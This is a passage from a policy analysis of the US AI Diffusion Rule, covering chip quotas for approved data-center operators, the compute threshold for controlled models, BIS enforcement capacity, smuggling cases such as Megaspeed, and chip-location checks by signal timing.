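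Before the first shipment, suppliers also had to obtain a certificate in which Calder promised to comply with the program's rules. They had to notify Calder in writing of the items they were sending under its authorization, either for each shipment or for several at once. Both sides had to keep these notices, so an official who found a discrepancy between a customs filing and Calder's ledger could have asked both for their copies.

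### Penalties

An operator had to notify BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement. Calder would have had to report its breach of the 50 percent limit in August 2026. BIS could then have revoked its status in one country or worldwide, refused it further chips or export licenses, and sought other penalties under US law.

BIS did not specify which failures would bring which penalties. A late inventory report and a deliberate diversion of chips could both lead to revocation, and BIS gave operators no set period to correct a mistake. BIS could have been lenient with a company briefly 1.6 percentage points over a limit, but Calder could not have counted on that when it planned the sale in Texas.

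Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an unauthorized transfer of 1,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the fine could have reached $50 million. Willful violations are crimes, with penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

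## Chips owned compared with compute used

Calder's ledger records where each chip was and that the group owned it, but not who used it or for what. In a large data center, the owner and the user can be different companies. BIS acknowledged in the preamble that separate companies might own the building, guard it, own the chips, control access to them and use their computing power.

### Owner, host, operator and customer

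Suppose Calder owns 1,000 H100s in Warsaw, a Polish company operates them, and a Brazilian developer rents them to train a model. A regulator could count the chips' computing power toward a limit for Calder as owner, Poland as host country, the Polish company as operator, or the Brazilian developer as customer. None of the rule's quantity limits counted it toward the customer.

| Limit | Owner | Host country | Operator | Customer |
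|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVEU percentages | Chips count toward its total | Determines which percentages apply | Needs its own approval | No limit |
| NVEU ceiling | Chips count toward its ceiling | Has a separate ceiling for each NVEU | Needs its own approval | No limit |
| Country allocation | No limit | Chips count toward its allocation | No limit | No limit |
| Small-order exemption | Chips count toward its ultimate parent's annual limit | No limit | Chips can count toward its limit instead if the owner is from Tier 1 | No limit |

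The owner's headquarters could still affect the outcome under the country allocation. In its table of the licensing rules, the law firm Covington applies the policy of denial only to companies from Tier 2. On that reading, Calder could have kept building in Warsaw after Poland's allocation ran out.

The operator's position was least clear under the NVEU ceiling, because BIS did not specify whether chips an operator ran for other owners also counted toward its own ceiling. If they did not, one Malaysian company could have run 40,000 H100s for each of five owners in early 2025, or 200,000 in total, while every owner stayed within its ceiling. If they did, the operator would have reached its ceiling with the first contract. BIS was worried about large clusters, and chips that belong to five owners can still form one cluster if a single company connects and runs them.

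### The models BIS controlled

The rule had few provisions on compute use, and most of them concerned training. These provisions applied to closed-weight models (those with unpublished weights) at or above the 10^26 threshold. BIS had put these models under a new control-list entry, 4E091.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained how to count the operations. For each piece of training data, a simple model performs two operations per parameter to produce an output and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with *N* parameters and *D* pieces of data therefore needs:

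operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a language model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The count included fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but not collecting or selecting data.

BIS also anticipated that a developer might divide the work between two models. Suppose a company trains model A with 8 × 10^25 operations, keeps its weights private, and uses it to generate training data for model B, whose own training takes 4 × 10^25 operations. Each model is below the threshold on its own. But if more than 10 percent of B's training used unpublished data from A, the company had to add to B's count both the operations used to train A and those used to generate the data. B's total would then be at least 1.2 × 10^26.

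The threshold could also rise. The entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. The restriction on training used the same definition, so it would have loosened automatically as open models improved, while the chip quotas had no such adjustment.

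Models built from published weights were also exempt if the developer's additional training stayed within a limit, which the preamble gives as 2 × 10^25 operations and the regulation as 2.5 × 10^25. In both texts, the limit rises to 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model if that figure is higher.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

The main restriction is in paragraph 7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidelines for approved operators. Without permission from BIS, an operator could not train a 4E091 model "in whole or in part" outside Tier 1. It also could not rent out computing power to train one for a company headquartered outside Tier 1. Calder could therefore have trained such a model in Texas or Dublin, but it could not have done even a tenth of the training in Malaysia.

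Fine-tuning a 4E091 model was allowed if it took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25, which 40,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform in about 37 days. BIS did not specify whether successive rounds of fine-tuning counted together. If each round had its own allowance, four rounds could use as many operations as the original training run.

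This permission was mostly useful to companies from Tier 1, because paragraph 8 restricted where operators could store the weights. In a Tier 2 country, a company from Tier 1 had to own or operate the facility. Calder could have kept and fine-tuned a controlled model in its Malaysian data center, but a Malaysian NVEU running its own data center could not even have stored the weights there.

BIS did not restrict inference, the use of a finished model to produce outputs. Operators could let customers' software send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), or rent out chips on which customers ran models themselves. BIS promised not to prohibit this unless it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. API access carried less risk than a copy of the weights because the developer kept control of the model. Someone with the weights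 could more easily remove the model's safeguards, and could keep using it indefinitely.

Paragraph 7 applied only to approved operators. The regulation placed no equivalent restriction on a Brazilian company that bought chips under an ordinary license, although BIS could have added one to the license. The new entry would have required a license to send a controlled model's weights abroad or transfer them to someone else in Brazil, but not to train or keep the model.

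### The warning sign for cloud providers

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs that a transaction may break export rules and that the company should investigate before going ahead. The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, for companies that rent out computing power. It applied if a provider was going to help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside Tier 1.

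The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to obtain one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be guilty of aiding and abetting a violation. But the red flag did not ban the training run or require the provider to tell BIS about the customer.

In the preamble, BIS was mainly concerned with American subsidiaries of foreign companies. A cloud provider in Virginia could give the trained model's weights to such a subsidiary without exporting anything, and the subsidiary could then copy them to its parent abroad in minutes.

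### A Brazilian developer renting chips in Texas

Suppose a Brazilian developer rents 20,000 H100s from Calder in Texas. The chips stay in the United States, so they use none of Brazil's allocation. They also count toward Calder's worldwide total, which lets Calder build more abroad.

The developer could train any number of models below the 4E091 threshold. For a larger model, Calder would need permission from BIS, because paragraph 7 covered customers headquartered outside Tier 1 wherever the chips were. An American competitor without validated status, whose chips had never left the country, would have only red flag 28 to consider. Validated status could therefore put a company at a disadvantage in its home market.

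The developer might have avoided paragraph 7 by renting through a subsidiary headquartered in Delaware, because the paragraph refers to the customer's headquarters but not to its ultimate parent. Red flag 28 refers to both, so Calder would still have had to ask about exports.

If the developer trained a controlled model in Texas, an application to export the weights to Brazil would face a presumption of denial. The developer could instead keep the weights in Texas and serve Brazilian users through an API. Brazil could then use a frontier model without having the chips or the weights, which is close to what BIS intended. But the developer would depend on an American data center operator and on American rules that could change.

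### A Chinese-owned company renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company wants to use 10,000 H100s in Malaysia. It would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy them, but if it rented them from a Malaysian data center, the chips would still belong to a Malaysian owner.

BIS had long treated compute rental as a service outside its export rules. The Japanese website Timewell quotes a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity does not ship anything to the user. The provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

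Researchers had pointed to this gap before 2025. In its response to the 2023 controls, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, described two options: restrict rented access to advanced chips for whole countries, or to all chips for particular users of concern. Both would depend on how well cloud providers checked their customers, since Chinese buyers might hide their identity or location. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* favored restrictions on particular users, such as companies on the Entity List. It warned that broad limits could weaken American cloud companies and deprive the United States of intelligence and leverage.

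The AI Diffusion Rule closed only part of the gap. If the Malaysian owner was an NVEU, it had to list the Singapore company as a customer. The owner could not train a 4E091 model for that company or let Chinese military or intelligence bodies use the chips. But it could rent the company all 10,000 H100s for inference or for training smaller models. At 40 percent of peak speed, that cluster would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, so the training restriction would have had little effect on this customer.

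Owners without validated status did not have to follow the NVEU conditions. Six Malaysian companies could each have bought 1,700 H100s as a small order and rented them to the same customer. The companies would have had to obey the general bans on military and certain other uses, but they would not have had to report who their customers were.

On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement about training models for companies headquartered in China and other Tier 3 countries. It warned that a license might be necessary in three situations:

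- a supplier sends chips to a cloud provider that it knows will use them for such training;
- a cloud provider begins to use chips it already has for such training;
- an American person or company supports the training.

These warnings applied when the company knew that someone would use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Malaysian provider that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would therefore not have needed a license under the statement. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for supporting military uses even if they had not broken any rule.

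BIS knew about the problem. In guidance to industry on diversion, it described Chinese operations that sought advanced chips "by accessing datacenters" as well as by smuggling them. BIS (2026) explained that it issued a separate rule in November 2026 to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the restrictions on shipments.

### Fifty thousand chips moved to research

Suppose that on 2 February 2026, the day after filing its chip accounts, Calder moves 50,000 H100s in Texas from handling customers' requests to its own AI research. The chips' owner, address and TPP stay the same, so if nothing else changes, Calder's next accounts will match the ones it just filed.

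By 1 August, those chips could have performed about 3 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. In Texas, Calder could have used all of those operations on one frontier model without asking BIS. An NVEU with 50,000 H100s in Malaysia could not have done that, but it could have used the same computing power for 30 experiments of 10^25 operations each. Paragraph 7 covered individual models and set no limit on total research.

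Approved operators had to log how customers and staff used their systems, including APIs and fine-tuning tools, and these logs would have shown the change. But the half-yearly accounts did not include the logs, so BIS would have had no particular reason to ask for them. An NVEU's customer list might also have become shorter, unless the NVEU kept the same customers and gave each less computing power.

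There is a reasonable case for leaving such changes out of the accounts, although a chip count alone shows very little about what an operator is doing with its chips. Cloud companies move chips between jobs all the time, and a full record would reveal a lot about their business and customers. A chip count also gives an upper limit on use without any logs. Even at peak speed all year, 50,000 H100s can perform only about 1.6 × 10^27 operations with 16-bit numbers, but that is enough for 15 models at the threshold.

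### Evidence for ownership caps and use caps

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of checking rules on large-scale computing into two parts. An inspector has to verify that a company's declarations about its computing are true and that the declared uses comply with the rules. The inspector also has to verify that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers.

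Checking a cap on chips owned takes less information than checking a cap on compute used. An inspector can compare the declared chips with those in the building, then look for clusters the owner has not declared. If both checks succeed, the inspector does not need to know whether the chips were training a model, serving customers or standing idle.

A cap on use needs the same checks, because a hidden cluster could perform uncounted operations. The inspector also needs evidence about the work that the declared chips performed. In Calder's case, that would mean distinguishing 50,000 chips that serve customers from 50,000 chips that run experiments. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of such evidence:

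- **Security features in the chips** could record traces of each job for confidential analysis.
- **Network taps** could copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- **Power meters and other sensors** could help estimate the total amount of computing. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on computers they trusted and check whether all the declared jobs added up to that total.

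Inspectors could also interview staff, encourage whistleblowers and use national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. The methods could also expose trade secrets or concentrate power in the hands of the inspectors.

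With better evidence of how buyers used exported chips, BIS could have made the rule less restrictive. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify this use, they might not need sweeping bans on whole countries, and chip companies could sell more. In January 2025, BIS did not have a tested system for verifying use.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, similarly distinguishes capping operations from capping hardware. A regulator could give each developer a monthly budget, such as 10^21 operations, and enforce it through a central cloud service or counters built into the chips. Or it could limit the combined speed of the chips a developer owned and used, with a central register and a way to verify each chip's location. The AI Diffusion Rule's limits were closer to the hardware cap, although they did not cover rented chips.

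### What a hardware cap restrains

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how much hardware it takes to develop better algorithms. He examined 36 innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. Where the original papers gave enough information, he estimated how many operations the experiments for each innovation took and how fast the hardware was.

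A cap of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, used a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

The two caps would have blocked different kinds of research. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's memory requirements among many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but the researchers tested it on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so a cap of eight H100s would have blocked it and a limit on operations would not. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible operations, often because they were faster methods of doing the same mathematics and did not require training a full model.

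Barnett's estimates have biases in both directions. The original papers usually leave out failed experiments and later tests at a larger scale, so actual compute use was higher. But researchers under a cap could have run smaller experiments or let them take longer. The study also excludes secret work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as methods used after pretraining. It is therefore stronger evidence that small clusters can produce important ideas than of the exact share a cap would block.

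Research is also using more hardware over time. Barnett found that the speed of the hardware used to develop these innovations had roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company could receive 1,700 H100s a year as a small order, more than 200 times the cap that blocked half of the innovations. The quotas could have kept a developer from training the largest models, but an ordinary buyer could still have done most of this research.

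Better algorithms would have weakened the quotas. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2025 would take about 4 × 10^24 by the end of 2027. A buyer with 1,700 H100s could then train a model of that capability in about two months instead of almost five years.

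## Whether the declared figures could have been checked

BIS stopped enforcing the rule before the first chip accounts were due, so it never learned how accurate operators' figures would have been. The design of the rule's checks gives some idea, as does BIS's experience with other export controls that rely on filings, certificates and site visits.

An operator could have reported too few chips or too many. By leaving out chips in Malaysia, it would have appeared to have more room under its limit there. By reporting chips it no longer had, it could have hidden a sale to China. A UVEU also had a reason to report nonexistent chips at home, because its foreign limits rose with its worldwide total. If Calder had falsely reported an extra 50,000 H100s in Texas, its limit in Malaysia would have risen by 3,500.

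Missing chips are easier to detect than hidden ones, because an inspector can visit the declared address and compare the number of chips there with the declared figure. To find chips that an operator has hidden, the inspector must first work out where they might be.

### Five sources of evidence

BIS could have checked an operator's figures against evidence from five main sources. For each source, the table gives one false statement that BIS could have caught and one that it would probably have missed.

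| Source | Could have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters' filings | An operator reports 4,000 new chips in Malaysia, but its suppliers declared 6,000 | An operator leaves out used chips that it bought from a local company |
| Certificates | A buyer assures two suppliers that it is within the small-order limit, but their shipments together exceed it | A front company promises not to resell its chips |
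| Records on request | An operator's total does not match its invoices and electricity bills | An operator forges a consistent set of records |
| Site visits | An operator reports chips that are no longer at the site | An operator leaves out a whole building |
| Outside security assessors | An operator claims to have guards and staff vetting that it lacks | An operator with excellent security understates its chips |

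Exporters' filings were probably the most useful routine check, because another company prepared them and BIS did not have to ask for them. They were least useful for checking Calder's imaginary chips in Texas, since a domestic sale involves no export filing. BIS could have asked for electricity bills instead, though an official would have needed a reason to request them. A company that claimed to have 50,000 busy H100s in a data center could not easily have explained why it was not paying for 35 megawatts of power.

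A certificate does not prove where chips are. It is mainly useful to prosecutors, who can later use it to show that a buyer knew the rules and lied about following them.

The outside assessors visited every year and knew data centers well, but their job was to attest to security. BIS could have asked them to count chips too, giving the agency an annual check at each site without using its own staff. But the operator would probably have paid the assessor, and might have chosen one that asked few questions.

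### What a site visit can establish

BIS calls its site visits end-use checks. It makes some before granting a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and the rest after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist in the United States selects a shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits the buyer, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

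- **favorable**, if the buyer is using the goods as the license and the regulations allow;
- **unfavorable**, if there are signs of diversion or another violation;
- **unverified**, if the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

An officer could check a large data center by sampling its servers instead of counting every chip. Suppose Calder reports 24,000 H100s at a Malaysian site, in 3,000 servers of eight chips each, but has secretly sold 60 servers. If the officer picks 150 servers at random from Calder's list and looks for each one, the officer has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The officer would need to match serial numbers, because an empty case looks much like a working server from the outside.

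Advance notice weakens this check, since Calder could borrow servers from another site for the day. The sample would also miss 5,000 more H100s if Calder kept them in a warehouse that is not on the list.

BIS's procedure starts from an individual shipment, so it was not well suited to checking quotas. An officer could confirm that 500 chips from one invoice had arrived without learning whether the operator had 20,000 or 40,000 in total. To check whether an operator was within its limit, officers would have had to examine its whole stock, ideally at several sites on the same day.

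The inspector general's audit also found weaknesses in how BIS chose and recorded its checks. The audit covered controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, not AI chips, but BIS would also have checked the operators' accounts. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or use the main document explaining which shipments to prioritize, and none had carried out a risk assessment of their region.

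Of the 676 checks in the audit, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. In the unverified cases, about 14 percent of the total, an officer could not establish what had happened to the goods or whether the buyer was legitimate. BIS chose the shipments it checked because they seemed risky, so the figures do not show how often ordinary buyers break the rules.

### BIS's staff and workload

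BIS had a budget of $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the American law firm Torres Trade Law. For 2027 it asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions, apparently its entire staff, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The increase would fund 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and support cases, 38 specialized engineers and 40 more export control officers abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

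The officers abroad carry out most of the site visits. There were 12 in June 2025, a month after the compliance date, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number at 25 when BIS made its 2027 request, which would raise it to more than 65. Tier 2 had roughly 120 countries, or about ten per officer in 2025, about five at the later staffing level and fewer than two if Congress grants the request. The officers also cover allied countries and every other kind of controlled product.

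The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before BIS had decided on a license. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. If there were 12 of them all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or between two and three a week. Even if all 73 countries had been in Tier 2, more than 40 Tier 2 countries would have had no check that year.

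The number of data centers that BIS would have had to monitor depended on how many operators it approved. If it had approved 40 operators with ten sites each, visiting every site once for each half-yearly account would have required 800 visits a year, equal to 43 percent of all the checks its officers made in 2025. BIS could reasonably have visited fewer sites, concentrating on those in countries with a history of diversion. But counting the chips in a large data center takes longer than confirming that a single machine has arrived.

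Licensing was also under strain. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, and notes that this was within the 90 days the law allows. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, describe processing times as the longest in more than 30 years. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, compared the 62 days with an average of 38 in 2023 in a letter on the committee's website (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She blamed BIS's current leadership and also criticized it for processing 20 percent fewer applications than the 2019 to 2023 average. But the average time had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of that increase came before the Trump administration took office.

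The rule would have added applications to this workload, although its exceptions for allies, small orders and validated operators would have kept the number down. Slow reviews would also have made the public dashboard of country quotas less useful, since it could have omitted two months of pending orders.

More money would not have solved these problems immediately. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) recommended that Commerce improve its workforce planning, and new officers need time to learn the regulations and build relationships with host governments. The inspector general's office reported that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus that it opened in the period under audit. If an operator had filed false accounts in August 2025, BIS might not have closed the case until after the three-year quotas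 had ended.

### Smuggling estimates and prosecutions

Nobody knows how many advanced AI chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from indirect evidence. The median is nearly three times a Tier 2 country's quota, if the chips were comparable to H100s. The estimate covers the year before the rule, when buyers in much of Tier 2 did not need a license.

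Court cases give firmer figures for individual schemes. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China unlawfully through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The charges are unproven, but they show why BIS could not treat suppliers' records as fully independent evidence, since an executive who is part of a scheme can help a customer produce convincing papers.

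At CSIS's price of $25,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 100,000 H100s. The real number was probably lower, since servers contain other expensive parts, but it could still have exceeded a country's quota of 50,000. If all the intermediaries had been in one Tier 2 country and had applied for licenses, BIS would have refused further orders once they had used up the quota. The smugglers would have needed about 59 unrelated buyers to move the same value in small orders in one year.

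The quota would therefore have limited the size of such a scheme or made it more complicated, but it would not have revealed where the servers went. If an intermediary in Malaysia had obtained a license for 20,000 chips and sent them to China, BIS's ledger would have continued to show 20,000 chips in Malaysia until an officer visited.

Liaw's case is one of several. In a joint statement in November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported that since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. These cases show that investigators can find large schemes, but not what share of such schemes they find.

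### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is a useful test because it bought so many chips. It was called 7Road International until March 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). Since 2023 it has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors, in hardware worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

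The two departments gave the official account in their joint statement. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. The departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not report finding any diversion.

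A week later, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything that US export rules cover, and BIS refuses these licenses by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had happened.

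If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have noticed Megaspeed's later orders because of their size. If Megaspeed's 136,000 processors had all been H100s, they would have filled the quotas of two countries and most of a third. Megaspeed would have needed licenses for several countries or validated status, and BIS would have examined its owners and plans before the chips arrived instead of afterwards. But chips that arrived before 2025 would not have counted toward the quotas, and the published total does not separate them from later purchases.

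Quotas would have been much less help in finding out what Megaspeed did with its chips. BIS needs an inspection or a tip to discover that a company like Megaspeed has sent chips to China. If the company keeps them in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese customer, an inspector's count of every chip will match the ledger and won't reveal the rental.

BIS can also take a long time to act on a site visit. It had visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive by the end of June 2025, but did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. It may have waited to protect the criminal case. Under the rule, BIS could at least have stopped approving new shipments during that time, without having to prove a crime.

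### Checking a chip's location by timing

A chip could report its own location, but BIS would need a way to verify the report. BIS suggested ping times to NVEUs for this purpose. The method is reliable because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key, which shows which chip is answering, and sends it back. If the server receives the answer *t* milliseconds after sending the number, the signal has made the journey in both directions, so the chip's distance in kilometers can be no more than:

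distance ≤ 300 × *t* / 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometers away, could not answer in under 13 milliseconds. A smuggler could not make it appear closer by relaying the messages through a computer in Singapore, because the messages would still have to travel to Hainan and back. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and copy it to a device in Singapore.

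The formula gives only a maximum distance. Signals travel through optical fiber at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely in a straight line, and the chip needs time to calculate its signature, so even a chip that has not been tampered with appears farther away than it is. Using servers in several cities can narrow down the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

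The method is better for ruling out China than for applying limits on individual countries. Many of Malaysia's data centers are in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Even a reply within half a millisecond would show only that a chip was within 75 kilometers of a Singapore server, an area that includes parts of both countries and some Indonesian islands. BIS could be confident that the chip had not gone to China but still not know which country's 7 percent limit it counted toward.

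Location checks also cover only chips that respond to them. A check can't distinguish a chip that has been smuggled and kept offline from one that is switched off or that its owner has disconnected for security reasons.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a network of several dozen trusted servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign the answers. But Ansari warns that researchers have repeatedly broken into similar protected areas in Intel processors.

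### The Chip Security Act and its critics

As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given Commerce 180 days after the bill became law to require a location-checking mechanism on advanced AI chips before export. License holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or that someone had tampered with it. The bill did not specify a method, so a manufacturer could have used software instead of redesigning its chips.

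In August 2025 Nvidia argued against building remote controls into chips, warning that backdoors and kill switches would help hackers and hostile governments. This objection is strongest for a feature that lets an outsider turn a chip off. A timing check only requires the chip to reply to a message, although a poorly designed version could still give attackers a way in or reveal where a customer keeps its machines. By December 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that could help customers check where their chips were.

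Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) reports that Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, did not think companies were ready to build such features into their chips and expected many false alarms that BIS would have to investigate. If an operator checked 100,000 chips every day and one in a thousand failed to respond in time, it would get 100 alerts a day. Repeating the test would clear most of them, but some chips would be offline for repairs or on a slow connection for weeks. Dunlap would rather spend the money on paperwork, end-use checks and tracing chips through the supply chain.

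Location checks could have helped BIS decide where to send its few officers. If two hundred servers in one building all stopped responding to the checks in the same week, that would be a better reason for a visit than a specialist's search through old shipping records.

### Which technical checks are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to use hardware and data-center records to enforce rules on AI computing and rated how close each was to practical use. The table gives the main examples.

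| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, rough estimates from power use, cloud companies' billing records, analysis of customs data |
| Near-term | Location checks by timing, a register of individual chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
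| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several governments, chips that cannot form large clusters |

The methods for checking where chips are and how many there are mostly fall in the first two groups, while those for checking what the chips have computed mostly need more research. The AI Diffusion Rule's main limits were on quantity and location, so BIS could have checked much of what operators declared with existing methods if it had had enough staff to use them.

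A register of individual chips would have been the most valuable addition. Each chip would have a unique number, and every owner would have to record its purchase, sale or disposal. BIS could then compare the register with manufacturers' production figures to find undeclared chips, instead of searching for hidden buildings. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories were making the most advanced types of chip in 2023, so the records would have to begin in only a few places. Owners could still make false entries, such as reporting a working chip as scrap, so inspectors would also have to examine some of the scrap.

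Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite images and other public information as additional evidence of undeclared data centers. Cooling equipment and power lines are hard to hide at a site with 50,000 chips, but they would be much less noticeable if those chips were spread across 30 sites with about 1,700 each.

Counters that record a chip's operations would take the longest to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have them. If the companies had started when BIS issued the rule in January 2025, the counters would have become widespread between mid-2030 and early 2033, at least two and a half years after the last of the published quotas expired.

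## The arguments for and against country caps

Even with better ways to count chips, people would still have disagreed about whether the United States should cap other countries' computing power at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 67 public comments on the rule by mid-May 2025. The rule's main defenders and critics agreed that China should not get the most advanced AI chips, but they disagreed about whether limiting sales to Brazil, Malaysia or Poland would help, and about what it would cost American companies.

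### Company positions and interests

Nvidia had over 80 percent of the market for graphics processing units, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025), so a quota on chips applied largely to its sales. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would make the United States less competitive without making the country safer.

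Oracle rents out computing power, and its plans for Malaysia would probably have taken it over the 7 percent limit for approved operators. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, attacked the rule in a series of posts. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) called it the worst government technology idea in history. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) proposed controlling only dangerous uses, such as weapons design, and the largest clusters. Both posts came out before BIS published the rule, so some details come from a draft.

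Microsoft took a middle position in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), asking the new administration to drop the quantity limits but keep the security standards for data centers. Both requests served its interests. It was expanding in Tier 2 countries, including a $700 million project in Poland, and as a large supplier to US federal agencies, it could have met the security standards more easily than most smaller competitors.

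The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, asked for "a significant rethink". It wanted simpler rules that did not push foreign customers toward other suppliers.

The most forceful outside defense of the rule came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the government to keep the rule, strengthen it and enforce it on schedule. Anthropic also stood to gain, because limits on foreign buyers would have left more chips for American AI developers, which it described as short of them. Controls on China also held back competitors such as DeepSeek.

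The case for the caps depended on four premises: that the location of large clusters matters, that clusters would otherwise move to less trusted countries, that buyers had no good alternative to American chips, and that the exemptions spared most buyers.

### Whether the location of large clusters matters

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, gave the first premise in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), promising that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy agreed in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* that hardware was the best point of control because every major AI company was short of computing power.

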